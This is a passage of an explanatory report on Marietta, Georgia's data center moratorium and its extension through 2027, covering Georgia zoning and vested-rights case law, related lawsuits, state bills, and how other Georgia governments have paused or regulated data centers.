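The ordinance would have put a lasting restriction on data centers in most of the city, as the mayor presented it, but it would also have let owners of heavy industrial land submit applications again, which the July pause had stopped.

Opponents had good reason to worry about the second effect, although the news reports don't quote any of them on the details of the ordinance. The proposed permit would have left each decision to a council that had approved both the Bells Ferry Road and Prime Storage rezonings, so anyone who disagreed with those votes had little reason to trust its discretion. A fixed distance from homes or a cap on megawatts would have depended less on the council's judgment.

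The ordinance was still the stronger measure in the long run, because it would have closed a possible way to build data centers on industrial land without the council's approval. The extension closes it only temporarily. The council might have been able to adopt the new limits and keep the pause until they were complete, but a pause becomes harder to justify once the rules it was meant to produce are in place.

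### What can the council do with the ordinance now?

Because the council only tabled the ordinance, it could later pass the same text, revise it or let it drop. The news reports don't give a date for its return. The council can still work on the code during the extension in 2027, and could end the pause early if it adopted new rules.

The planning commission must review any change to the zoning code, and the council must give public notice and hold a hearing before it votes. After the commission's review, the council can modify a proposal without sending it back. It could easily add a definition, a size cap or noise standards to the existing draft. It could also remove a protection at that stage, so residents would need to read the version up for a vote, even if they had already seen the one the commission reviewed.

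## What can a moratorium lawfully do in Georgia?

A Georgia city can stop accepting data center applications for a limited time while it rewrites its rules, but it can't use the pause to cancel rights that landowners already have. Marietta's pause will last 541 days, from July 8, 2026 to December 31, 2027. It probably isn't a taking of property, because owners can still use their land for anything else the zoning allows. The city is more vulnerable to a challenge over procedure, since the leading Georgia case in favor of moratoriums involved a pause of only about a month.

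### Where does the city's power come from?

The Georgia constitution directly gives every city and county the power to zone. The same clause, quoted in the Northwest Georgia Regional Commission's *Legal Foundations of Planning and Zoning in GA* (2017), lets the state legislature pass general laws "establishing procedures for the exercise of such power".

The main law of this kind is the Zoning Procedures Law, chapter 66 of Title 36 of the state code. It requires a local government to advertise and hold a public hearing before making a "zoning decision". A zoning decision is a final legislative action that adopts a zoning ordinance, changes its text, rezones a property, zones newly annexed land or grants a special use permit.

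Courts can throw out an ordinance if the government skipped these steps. In Tilley Properties v. Bartow County (1991), the state supreme court held the county's zoning ordinance invalid because it did not comply with the law, according to *Zoning Cases*, a review of Georgia precedents. The definition of a zoning decision doesn't mention moratoriums, so courts have had to decide whether it covers them.

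### What have the courts held about moratoriums?

A local government can't make an arbitrary permit system lawful by calling it a moratorium. In 1985 Monroe County, in central Georgia, had no zoning. Its commissioners adopted a "Moratorium on Commercial Development" that banned new commercial building without their permission. The moratorium had no end date, and the commissioners had no written standards for granting permission. They refused only one of the first 24 applications. Then, after a hearing attended by opponents of a proposed rock quarry, they turned down the company that wanted to open it.

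In *Davidson Mineral Properties, Inc. v. Monroe County* (1987), the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled for the company. It found that the commissioners had uncontrolled discretion and that the rules were too vague to enforce. It also held that the county could not refuse the quarry based on a zoning ordinance it had not yet adopted. The court did not decide whether a county may adopt a genuine temporary pause, because the county's measure was not one.

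Marietta needs a moratorium because the ordinance that the council tabled in November gives the city no grounds to refuse a building permit to a developer who meets every current rule. This matters most on industrial land, where the existing code may not require a council vote.

The Supreme Court of Georgia upheld a pause on applications for large signs in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001). Roswell had stopped accepting the applications until January 1, 2000, after a judge struck down its sign ordinance in November 1999. A billboard company filed four anyway. The trial court had ordered the city to grant them because it adopted the pause without the required notice.

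The supreme court reversed that order. It held that the pause was not a "final legislative action" and therefore not a zoning decision. The majority relied on several facts: the pause lasted about a month, covered only signs above a certain size, and came just after the city had lost its existing rules in court. A hearing on the pause would also have given the public little to discuss, and the city did hold a hearing on the new sign rules.

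Two justices disagreed with that reasoning. Justice Benham thought the majority had invented a statutory exemption for "reasonable" pauses. Benham would still have upheld the pause, reasoning that it was not zoning because it applied equally to every zoning district in the city. Justice Carley argued in dissent that the pause was final for the company because it ended the company's right to use the old sign rules.

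### Did Marietta need to hold a hearing?

Marietta may have needed a hearing for the extension, even if it didn't need one for the first pause. Like Roswell's pause, both of Marietta's measures are temporary, cover one kind of use and are meant to give the city time to write rules. But no court had struck down Marietta's code, and 541 days is about 18 times as long as the Roswell pause. The majority noted that Roswell had not banned applications "for a long time" and contrasted it with a Minnesota case in which a city held up a building permit for nine years. Marietta's pause falls between the two in length, and the supreme court has not said how long a pause can last before it requires a hearing. Benham's approach would protect a citywide pause of any length, but no other justice joined it.

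It is unclear whether the city advertised a hearing on the extension. It should have advertised one on the code amendment on the same agenda, but a notice that the council might end the pause is not clear notice that it might add a year. If a court decided that the extension was a zoning decision and the city had not given proper notice, the extension would be void, and developers could apply under the old code from January 1, 2027. The council could remove most of this risk by advertising a hearing and voting again.

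Anyone who wants to make this argument in court may have only 30 days after the vote. The 30-day limit for challenging a special land use permit in superior court applies to local zoning decisions generally, according to *Key Issues in Making Zoning & Land Use Decisions*, a legal paper on Georgia practice. For a vote on November 12, the deadline could fall in mid-December 2026. It might not apply if the extension is not a zoning decision. An owner whose application the city refuses in 2027 could probably also challenge that refusal.

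### When does an owner gain a vested right?

A vested right is a landowner's legal entitlement to proceed under the rules in force before a change. In Georgia, an owner can gain one before starting construction.

The basic rule, set out in Barker v. County of Forsyth (1981), is that an owner who has spent substantial money in reliance on the existing zoning and on officials' assurances is entitled to a permit despite a later zoning change. The case concerned an alpine slide, a track that people ride down a hillside. The owner claimed that county officials had said the zoning would allow it with some changes. Some officials denied giving assurances, so the state supreme court left the facts for a trial.

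A case from Marietta's own county extended the analysis. In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *WMM Properties, Inc. v. Cobb County* (1986), a company successfully challenged zoning stipulations on 156 acres. *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, a guide by Georgia land-use lawyers, treats this as the leading decision on the subject. It recognizes four things that an owner may be able to rely on:

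- a building permit or other permit, once the government has issued it
- the law in force when the owner properly filed a permit application
- a development plan that the government has approved, formally or informally
- officials' assurances that they will probably issue a permit

A moratorium doesn't override these rights. In *Cannon v. Clayton County* (1985), the county had stopped issuing building permits to owners who wanted to put mobile homes on land zoned for that use. The Supreme Court of Georgia found that the owners had a vested interest in the existing zoning because they had spent money relying on it and on official assurances.

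An issued permit gives an owner the best protection. According to the lawyers' guide, the owner keeps the right to build even without spending much money. The Supreme Court of Georgia likewise held in *Keenan v. Acker* (1970) that a government may not revoke a valid permit because it has since rezoned the land. But the permit must be valid. *Vested Rights And Nonconforming Uses*, another legal paper, describes a developer in Union County who gained no vested right from a permit for a subdivision that violated the flood control ordinance.

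| What the owner has | Likely protection from a new moratorium | Marietta example |
|---|---|---|
| A pending rezoning application | Little, because the owner is asking for new rules | Prime Storage in July 2026 |
| An approved rezoning | Depends on what the government approved and what the owner spent afterward | Bells Ferry Road, and Prime Storage since August |
| A properly filed permit application that meets current rules | Usually a decision under those rules | None reported |
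| A valid building permit | Strong | None reported |

### Did the law require Marietta's two exemptions?

The council probably could have included Prime Storage in the July moratorium. The company had asked for a rezoning, and applying before a moratorium generally doesn't give an owner the right to one. In August, utility commission candidate Shelia Edwards questioned whether the council really had no way to delay the project further, and she was probably right to. The council may still have thought it unfair to stop a case a week after the planning commission had voted on it.

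The exemption for Bells Ferry Road is easier to justify. The council had rezoned that land for a particular data center plan, a much clearer commitment than an official's remark about an alpine slide. But a vested right would also depend on how much the developer spent because of the rezoning. The price of land bought before June 2025 would count for little, and the developer has not published its later spending. In August 2026, East Cobb News' *Cobb extends data center moratorium with code changes coming* reported that the site still had no data center proposal, so there was apparently no permit application to protect either.

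The exemption may have spared the city from arguing these questions in court, but it doesn't give the developer a vested right. If the council later tried to reverse the rezoning, a court would still look at what the city had approved and what the developer had spent.

### When does a pause become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. The main case on moratoriums is the US Supreme Court's Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002).

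Between 1981 and 1984, the Tahoe agency stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Many owners had bought their lots to build homes. They argued that even a temporary ban on all economic use is automatically a taking. The court disagreed, 6 to 3. It reasoned that a property's value includes its use after the ban ends, so a pause does not make the property worthless.

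The court said such claims should be decided under the test from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). Under that test, a judge weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. No single factor decides the case, and the length of the pause is one fact the judge considers.

The court also wrote that it "may well be true" that a moratorium of more than a year should be "viewed with special skepticism", and developers like to quote the second phrase. But the court declined to treat every delay of over a year as unconstitutional, since a lower court had found the 32 months reasonable.

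Marietta's 541-day moratorium is a little over half as long as the Tahoe pause and much narrower. An owner in the light industrial district can still build a warehouse. At Powers Ferry Place, city staff had found that the storage business was a viable use without a data center. At 8% interest, a $10 million loan for a site would cost about $1.2 million over 541 days, but a judge would be unlikely to see that as equivalent to taking the site.

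The city's reason for needing such a long pause is the weaker part of its position. The Tahoe agency was writing a complicated plan for a whole region, whereas Marietta already had a draft ordinance when the council extended the pause. 95.5 WSB reported that members wanted more information and public feedback. That is an ordinary reason for a delay, but it would be less convincing in court if the city held no meetings and produced no new draft in 2027. It would help the city to show some progress by July 8, 2027, when the pause will pass one year.

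Georgia owners can also challenge zoning under a state test that doesn't require a taking of the whole property. According to the Northwest Georgia Regional Commission, this traditional challenge depends on whether the zoning significantly harms the owner and has too little connection to public health, safety and welfare. An owner blocked by a moratorium could adapt this argument. The city would answer that rules on noise and generators serve the public and that the harm is temporary.

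### How does a developer prepare a challenge?

Developers often prepare for a lawsuit before the council votes. Prime Storage's rezoning application, which is in the City of Marietta's case file, included a page titled "Constitutional Challenge" that raised due process, compensation and equal protection claims.

This was mostly a legal precaution, because Georgia owners generally have to raise constitutional objections and vested-rights claims with the local government before they can use them in court. In a case published by FindLaw, an owner named Cooper lost to Athens-Clarke County because Cooper had never taken the claim to the county commission.

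Prime Storage's page also looks like a standard form. It describes a rezoning from CRC "to the category of CRC" and challenges all the classifications in between, although the two districts are the same. It includes no appraisal or figure for the company's losses, and the company would have needed evidence beyond what was in its application to succeed.

The page's objection was to the zoning, not the moratorium, which the council had not yet adopted. A developer challenging the moratorium would more likely file an application, let the city refuse it, and raise any vested rights claim with the city before going to court. Owners used to have to seek compensation from the state before bringing a federal takings claim, but the US Supreme Court removed that requirement in Knick v. Township of Scott (2019).

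### How do the Savannah and DeKalb texts differ?

How a city writes a moratorium can make it easier to defend. Savannah and DeKalb County, which covers the eastern side of metro Atlanta, took very different approaches. The City of Savannah presented its draft to the council on August 27, 2026, in *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). DeKalb County's *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025) extended a pause in December 2025 that had begun that July.

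| | Savannah draft | DeKalb resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Long list covering water, power, noise, heat, generators, traffic and gaps in the zoning code | Short statement about power, water and general welfare |
| Scope | Data centers of 10 MW or more, and any conversion of a warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet | All new data centers and all expansions |
| Exceptions | City manager decides, using five written criteria, with an appeal to the council | None |
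| Vested rights | A written claim within 30 days, based mainly on a permit and substantial spending | Protects existing operations but has no process for unfinished projects |
| Expiry | 155 days, with one possible extension of 60 days | March 26, 2026, unless shortened or extended |

Savannah's draft moratorium cites Davidson as the reason for its exception criteria and Roswell as support for a temporary pause. The city could extend it only by finding that its study is unfinished. The moratorium could last at most 215 days, about 40% of Marietta's total. It would also freeze pending applications but preserve their filing dates. Marietta could have done the same with Prime Storage's application.

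The exceptions would be hard to get because an applicant has to prove every criterion by clear and convincing evidence, including that a refusal would leave the land with no economically viable use. The vested rights clause may also be too narrow, and a city can't narrow a constitutional right by ordinance. For most new construction, the clause requires both a building permit and substantial spending, while the lawyers' guide describes a valid permit as enough.

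DeKalb's version is simpler to administer, and because nobody can grant an exception, it avoids the uncontrolled discretion that caused Monroe County's moratorium to fail. But an owner with a serious vested rights claim has no obvious place to bring it. DeKalb also defines a data center to include any "physical room" that houses equipment for running applications, which could, if read literally, stop an office from adding a server closet.

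A way to claim a vested right and a list of what the city plans to study would both make Marietta's pause easier to defend, but the public descriptions of the extension mention neither.

### Who has sued over a data center moratorium?

The closest comparison is a dispute in DeKalb County, where the developer Shadowbox Studios owns about 155 acres of light industrial land. It planned a film studio there but switched entirely to a data center in July 2024. DeKalb County's *Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) Application* (2026) contains a letter from its lawyers setting out the case.

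DeKalb's zoning code did not list data centers, just as Marietta's doesn't. According to the letter, county staff confirmed in writing three times between June 2023 and February 2025 that the zoning allowed a data center. In one email, the zoning administrator compared a data center to a communications utility or a warehouse. Shadowbox says it has spent about $36.7 million since the switch, including $14.7 million after the last assurance. The county adopted its moratorium on July 8, 2025, nine days before a meeting it had scheduled with Shadowbox about the company's application. Shadowbox applied in March 2026, and in June the county refused to review the application.

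The county's best precedent is *Brown v. Carson* (2022), in which a planning director told an owner that the zoning allowed 9,000-square-foot lots, and the owner spent $83,000. The state supreme court found that this was not the kind of assurance that creates a vested right, according to the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Carson v. Brown* (2023). Shadowbox's lawyers reply that the owner in *Brown* could have looked up the lot size, while Shadowbox had to ask because the code didn't address its question. This is a good distinction, and Shadowbox received its assurances in writing.

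County staff called the claim premature, denied that the emails had created any vested right, and recommended that the board reject the appeal (DeKalb County, 2026). Capital B reported that Shadowbox and an affiliated company have since sued and that the county's pause now runs until March 30, 2027. There is no reported ruling on whether the pause is lawful.

An industrial landowner in Marietta could make the same comparison with a warehouse. If a city official agreed in writing and the owner then spent millions of dollars, the city could face a similar claim.

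Developers have brought other cases outside Georgia:

- **Nashville, Tennessee.** DC Blox, an Atlanta company planning a data center near the Nashville Zoo, sued the city government in federal court on August 11, 2026. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a zoning administrator had found the use acceptable before the city adopted its pause. The suit also alleges that the city's legal director promised to do whatever the city could to stop the project, according to Nashville Scene.
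- **Chatham County, North Carolina.** Eco TIP says it spent more than $11 million on a data center project and had a county zoning permit from October 2025, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Eco TIP's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to strike down the moratorium or exempt the project.
- **Texas.** A developer filed a $100 million suit claiming that a county had no authority to adopt a moratorium, according to the law firm Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*.

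These cases are of limited use in predicting how a Georgia court would rule. Eco TIP relies partly on North Carolina statutes on vested rights and "permit choice". The Texas argument about authority would be harder to make against a Georgia city, whose zoning power comes from the state constitution. A challenger in any state could claim that a government aimed its pause at one unpopular project, but that claim fits Marietta badly because the council exempted the two projects people were protesting.

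Nobody appears to have sued Marietta over its moratorium. It did not cover the owners with the most money at stake, and a new developer may find it cheaper to look for land elsewhere than to sue.

### Could the state limit or impose a moratorium?

Georgia legislators introduced two bills in 2026 to limit local moratoriums, but neither seems to have left committee. *House Bill 1315* would have capped a moratorium on zoning decisions at 180 days and barred the local government from renewing it for 365 days after it expired. *Senate Bill 611* would have set the cap at 90 days, with the same 365-day bar on renewal. Both had exceptions for emergencies and imminent threats to public health or safety.

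Marietta's first pause, at 176 days, would have just complied with the House bill. The extension would have violated that bill, because it covers exactly the 365 days in which the city could not have renewed the pause. Under the Senate bill, even the first pause would have been nearly twice the limit.

The bills would also have let owners sue for lost development value, financing costs and higher property taxes if a moratorium ran past the cap. To allow this, the bills would have waived the immunity that normally protects governments from many claims for damages. The risk of being sued could discourage a city more than the cap itself, because a single large developer might claim millions of dollars.

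Their stated purpose was to reduce the cost of housing, but their limits would also have applied to data centers. A separate cap on permit moratoriums covered only commercial and residential land, so a city might have been able to halt permits on industrial land for longer. The section on damages, however, had no exception for industrial land.

A House committee tabled HB 1315 on February 25, 2026, after associations of cities and counties urged caution, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee tables HB 1315 after infrastructure, sovereign‑immunity concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary. FastDemocracy's *SB 611* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after it went to committee on March 3. Georgia bills don't carry over into a new two-year legislative term, so supporters would have to file them again in January 2027. If they did, cities might argue that a cap on a moratorium's length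 limits the zoning power itself, not just the procedure for using it. Neither 2026 bill specified whether it would apply to a moratorium already in force, which would matter a lot to Marietta.

Other Georgia legislators instead backed a bill that would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, according to Hoodline's *Roswell doubles down on data center freeze as city pumps the brakes* (2026), an AI-assisted article. The bill would have kept data centers out of Marietta for about a year after the city's own pause ends. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on AI data centers, but construction has continued.

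## What happened when other Georgia governments paused data centers?

Most of these governments extended their pauses. Athens-Clarke County adopted permanent rules in April 2026. Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, approved a $17 billion data center campus that same month, after its own pause. DeKalb County's pause has lasted almost 17 months, and the county voted down the rules it spent the first year writing.

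The Current (2026), a news site that covers coastal Georgia, counted 11 Georgia counties with data center pauses by April 2026. More local governments have adopted pauses since, so this table covers only some of the state's pauses.

| Government | Pause began | Result so far | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens-Clarke County | By early 2026 | Adopted permanent rules on April 7, 2026 | Rules adopted, with more requested from planners |
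| Coweta County | Before April 2026 | Approved a $17 billion campus in April 2026 | Campus has approval |
| DeKalb County | July 2025 | Several extensions; rejected rules on June 23, 2026 | Paused until March 30, 2027 |
| Cobb County | February 2026 | One extension; draft rules | Paused until February 24, 2027, unless commissioners end it sooner |
| Bulloch County | By spring 2026 | Extensions in May and December; rejected a permanent ban | Paused until about mid-2027 |
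| Cherokee County | July 2026 | One extension | Paused until about February 2027 |
| Rockdale County | Before September 2026 | Extension to September 8, 2026 | Unclear |
| Milton | June 2026 | Extended a 30-day pause | Unclear |
| Roswell | 2026 | Extended a short pause | Unclear |
| Powder Springs | May 2026 | First pause, for one year | Paused until about May 2027 |
| Kennesaw | October 2026 | First pause, for six months | Paused until about April 2027 |

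The dates for Powder Springs and Kennesaw, also cities in Cobb County, are less certain than most. The Atlanta Focal's *Marietta City Council Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026) reported only that Marietta's extension followed similar actions by other cities in the county.

### What has Cobb County done?

Cobb County commissioners unanimously adopted a pause of up to six months in February 2026, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Cobb County temporarily pauses new data center development*. In August they extended it by 180 days "on consent", which usually means a board passes a group of items without debating each one. The extension was expected to last until at least early February 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026). East Cobb News gave the date as February 24, which makes sense if the extension began when the first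 pause ended.

Nobody had formally proposed a data center on the county's land. The problem was that the county's 1972 code doesn't mention data centers. According to the commissioners' agenda, they were most similar to a warehouse or a private utility, and owners can build either on industrial land without a vote. Marietta's code has a similar gap. A developer who argued in the city that a data center is like a warehouse could point out that the county next door had already accepted that argument.

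Cobb's autumn code package does contain data center rules. Cobb County's *2026 Code Amendments* (2026), which the county distributed on September 4, would allow data centers only on light and heavy industrial land, with a special land use permit for each. The rules would apply to facilities that exceed 30,000 square feet or use more than 3 MW. They include:

- a lot of 5 to 30 acres and a height limit of 50 feet, which also applies to equipment
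- a distance of 300 feet between the data center, including its outdoor equipment, and any property line it shares with homes, schools, daycares, churches or parks
- noise limits of 65 dBA by day and 55 dBA at night where the site adjoins homes
- generator tests only on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., and no other on-site power except during outages
- closed-loop cooling
- a bond to pay for clearing the site afterward

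Several of these rules would have helped at Powers Ferry Place. The night limit is 5 dB below Marietta's, so it allows about a third as much sound energy, and it explicitly covers backup generators. The testing hours would let neighbors sleep. The rule on on-site power would ban everyday generator use, which Marietta's reported stipulations do not.

The distances would leave little room to build on the smallest lots. A square 5-acre lot is about 467 feet on each side. If homes adjoined one side, the 300-foot distance there and the draft's 100-foot buffers on the other sides would leave about 18,000 square feet for the building and all its outdoor equipment. The draft's 50-foot setback from nonresidential property would have no effect because the buffer is twice as wide.

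The draft sets no upper limit on megawatts. A 30-acre lot could hold about 980,000 square feet of floor space. At the power density planned for Bells Ferry Road, a data center that size would draw roughly 300 MW. A developer would still need the commissioners' permission and a utility able to supply the power.

Commissioners were due to hear the proposals on September 22, according to 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County considers changes to housing rules and data center limits* (2026). East Cobb News listed the final vote for October 27, but it is unclear how commissioners voted.

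Even if the county adopted every rule, none would apply to a site inside Marietta, because the county's zoning code stops at the city limits. Two of the subdivisions near Powers Ferry Place are outside the city. The county could keep a data center 300 feet from an adjoining subdivision if the site were also outside the city, but if the site were inside Marietta, the same homes would depend on the Marietta council for that protection.

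### How have nearby governments used short pauses?

Cherokee County, north of Cobb, adopted a 30-day pause in July 2026 and scheduled an August 18 hearing on extending it, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). In August, the commissioners extended the pause by 180 days. WSB-TV reported that the county had no data center ordinance and no pending applications.

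Starting with a pause of about a month is legally safer because the state supreme court upheld one of similar length in the Roswell sign case. A government can stop applications quickly, then hold an advertised hearing before it commits to a longer pause. Marietta took more legal risk by starting with 176 days.

Rockdale County, east of Atlanta, paused data centers and battery storage together and extended separate pauses on some residential projects to the same date, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*. The county wanted to overhaul its development laws. Aligning the pauses may be efficient for planners, but a dispute over housing could delay rules for data centers, or vice versa.

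### Why did DeKalb County reject its own rules?

DeKalb's commissioners rejected the rules after opponents argued that the rules offered too little protection and that the public had not had enough time to read them. Many opponents did not want data centers under any rules.

DeKalb County first set its pause to end on December 16, 2025. It then extended the pause to March 26, 2026 (DeKalb County, 2025), and later voted to move the end date to June 23 and then to September 30. When the current extension ends on March 30, 2027, the pause will have lasted nearly 21 months, about three months longer than Marietta's.

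Most of the delay came after the first draft. Planning staff brought a proposal to the county's five community councils, which advise on zoning, in August 2025, a month after the pause began. None of the five supported it then, and only one did in October. Several wanted to see a finished version first. The planning commission recommended approval in November by a 5-0 vote with one abstention, according to DeKalb County (2026). In January the county commissioners postponed their vote until May because Commissioner Robert Patrick wanted to see what state legislators would do, according to *DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12* (2026), a post on the local blog PRISM DeKalb.

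The drafts sorted data centers by size. On industrial land, they would have worked roughly as follows:

| Class | Floor area in square feet | January 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 20,000 | No special permit | No special permit |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999, with no substation | No special permit | Special land use permit |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999, with a substation | Special land use permit | Special land use permit |
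| Campus | 500,000 or more | Special land use permit | Special land use permit and a cap of 1 million |

A fifth class, for accessory data centers under 2,000 square feet, covered server rooms in office districts. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026) also lists closed-loop or other water-saving cooling, separate studies of noise, water and energy, and a distance of half a mile from major transit stops. It would have measured sound in both dBA and dBC, which could have detected the low hum that Cobb's draft might miss.

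Some buildings didn't fit any of the classes. A 150,000-square-foot building without a substation was too large to be medium but didn't meet the description of major. A 50,000-square-foot building with its own substation didn't fit either, and such buildings may become common because power density is rising.

Accounts also disagree on how far a data center had to be from homes. *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026) and *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (WABE, 2026) both reported that the June draft raised the distance from 500 feet to 750. But the county's summary lists 500 feet from residential land and 750 feet from parks and trails. The summary may be out of date, since the reports describe the latest draft. A 500-foot limit rules out about 18 acres around a single point, compared with about 41 acres for a 750-foot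 limit.

The commissioners had also disagreed on how much time they needed. On June 9 they voted 5 to 2 for another 100 days, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026). Commissioner Ted Terry had wanted a year, and Michelle Long Spears had suggested nine months. WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* reports that the county attorney advised them to listen to staff on how long the work would take. That is good advice for Marietta too, where nobody has publicly explained why the council needs a full year.

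At the June 23 meeting, at least a dozen residents spoke against the fourth draft, which the county had published less than a week earlier. Nobody spoke for it. The commissioners first voted 5 to 2 to postpone the decision until August 11. Late that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Patrick moved to reconsider, and the commission unanimously rejected the rules. Davis Johnson said that both she and the public wanted a denial, while Patrick gave no reason.

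Gina Mangham told the commissioners that residents did not want data centers in the county, "period". To someone with that view, a code that says where data centers can go looks like an invitation to build them. But Commissioner LaDena Bolton said, according to Williams, "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them."

Bolton had the better argument, at least in DeKalb. The developer Shadowbox was already relying on staff emails about a code that didn't mention data centers. Rejecting the rules left the code unchanged and made the county depend on its pause. The vote didn't create an outright ban either, though opponents could reply that the county should have written one.

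The planning department wrote afterward that it hoped future rules would build on its work. There is no sign yet of a fifth draft, so the court in Shadowbox's lawsuit may decide what the old code allows before the commissioners replace it.

### Which governments finished their rules?

Athens-Clarke County replaced its moratorium with permanent rules on April 7, 2026. It now treats data centers as a heavy industrial use and requires a separate vote on each one, according to Athens Politics Nerd's *2026 Local Ordinances* (2026). That night, commissioners also asked the planning commission to draft more rules, including limits on size and clustering, energy and water plans, and a plan for taking down a closed data center, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

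Statesboro, a college town in southeast Georgia, also chose a permit system. The city's *Unified Development Code Amendments* (2026) are more favorable to the industry than most. One of their stated purposes is to match private investment in data centers with the city's economic goals, and they note that data centers place little demand on schools and roads.

Bulloch County, which surrounds Statesboro, has kept its pause. Its commissioners extended it in May 2026 to research the effects of data centers and update local rules, according to Georgia CEO's *Bulloch County Extends Data Center Moratorium as Leaders Consider Zoning Changes* (2026). On September 1 they rejected a permanent ban, 4 to 3, with the chairman breaking the tie, according to Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). On December 1 they voted 3 to 0 to extend the pause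 another six months, according to Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). Developers can now apply for permits in Statesboro but not in the surrounding county. If Cobb County lifts its pause before Marietta does, they could apply in the county but not in the city.

Other counties have adopted rules too, though a pause did not necessarily come first:

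- Jones County voted 5 to 0 in January 2026 for rules under which data centers are not automatically allowed. Some residents had wanted a moratorium instead, according to Georgia CEO's *Jones County Commissioners Approve New Data Center Text Amendment Amid Tension* (2026).
- Floyd County approved rules in August in front of a packed room, as reported by Crowder (2026), in *Floyd County Commission approves data center regs*.
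- Hall County adopted rules on September 10 about where data centers can go and what developers must do to get approval, according to Gainesville Times' *Hall County approves data center rules and zoning updates* (2026).

In November, leaders in Paulding County, west of Cobb, voted 5 to 2 to advance new limits on data centers, including on how close they can be to residential areas, according to 95.5 WSB's *New plan to regulate data center development advances in Paulding County* (2026).

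Governments with a permit system can vote either way on a data center. Coweta County's pause did not keep out Project Sail, a $17 billion campus. Douglas County commissioners voted 4 to 1 in July 2026 to deny a data center permit, after a meeting that drew residents on both sides, according to 95.5 WSB's *Douglas County commissioners deny permit for proposed data center* (2026). The Douglas vote shows that case-by-case permits don't always end in approval, though Marietta residents who fear that outcome can point to Coweta.

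### Do pauses work?

Pauses stop new applications for a while. It's much less clear that they produce better rules, and nobody seems to have studied this systematically.

Georgia governments that pause data centers often don't finish their rules on time. Cobb distributed a draft about six months after its pause began. DeKalb's planners had one in about a month, and Marietta had one ready for a vote in four months. Getting elected officials and residents to agree takes longer. More time helps only if officials use it to talk to people, and DeKalb's experience is discouraging. Its planners held discussions for a year and still published the last draft too late for residents to study it.

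It is harder to judge whether projects move elsewhere. Shadowbox stayed in DeKalb and went to court. Developers with a large site have often already spent heavily on land and power, so waiting may be cheaper than moving. A developer still looking for a site can skip a city with a pause without leaving a public record. Cobb and Cherokee had no applications when they extended their pauses, so there was no known project to drive away.

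Developers have argued against pauses mainly through lawyers. Shadowbox's complaint concerns fairness to one owner and does not address whether the county needed better rules.

Some of the claims officials and opponents have made about harm during these pauses are better supported than others. Terry warned DeKalb's commissioners about heat and cited an Arizona State University study that found measurable warming in neighborhoods next to data centers. The study is real evidence, although the effect in DeKalb would depend on the size and design of the site. But according to the county's staff report, one 2.5 MW backup generator can release over 25,000 pounds of toxic emissions an hour. That figure can't be right, because a diesel generator of that size burns roughly 175 gallons of fuel an hour, which produces about 4,000 pounds of carbon dioxide and, under the federal Tier 2 limit, around 35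 pounds of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel.

At the September meeting, Bulloch Commissioner Nick Newkirk put a loudspeaker on the dais and measured 60 decibels at the back of the room. Newkirk had measured a similar level near Colossus 2, a giant AI data center in the Memphis area. Marietta's ordinance allows 60 decibels outside a home all night. The Marietta council could hold the same demonstration at its next town hall.

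### What could Marietta copy, and at what size?

Athens is the closest model for Marietta because its rules resemble the ordinance that Marietta tabled. Athens adopted basic limits and ordered stricter ones on the same night. Marietta's council could do the same in 2027 without waiting for a perfect ordinance.

Cobb's draft includes specific numbers, which the reported terms of Marietta's ordinance lacked. The 300-foot distance would be easy to defend in Marietta, since the city already requires the same distance between truck terminals and residential land. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so a fan is about 16 dB quieter at 300 feet than at 50. Increasing the distance from 300 feet to 750 would reduce the noise by another 8 dB but rule out about six times as much land around each home, which could amount to a ban in a city as built-up as Marietta.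 Noise from a wide bank of fans fades more slowly at close range, so the city would also need a strict noise limit.

Cobb's 3 MW threshold also looks about right. One large backup generator produces about that much, so a data center above the threshold would usually need more than one and could produce the combined noise that Richardson worried about. Savannah's draft pause starts at 10 MW, which would cover the 18 MW Prime Storage project but still let a developer build a 9.9 MW data center next to an apartment complex. A threshold at Marietta Power's 20 MW limit would not cover Prime Storage.

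Floor area alone is a weaker test. Server space of 19,000 square feet could use more than 10 MW at the density Prime Storage plans, yet DeKalb's draft would have treated a building that size as minor. Cobb avoids this problem by counting a facility that meets either the size or the power test.

Marietta shouldn't copy Cobb's definition word for word, though, because it could include a hospital. The definition covers any facility with more than 3 MW of demand and large computer systems that serve "off-site users." Wellstar's hospital in Marietta uses about 8 MW on average, so it could count as a data center if its computers also serve doctors at other clinics. Statesboro's definition covers only facilities "primarily dedicated" to housing computer equipment. Combining that wording with Cobb's 3 MW threshold would leave the hospital out and keep Prime Storage's project in, as long as the city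 applied the test to the converted part of the building, not the storage units around it.
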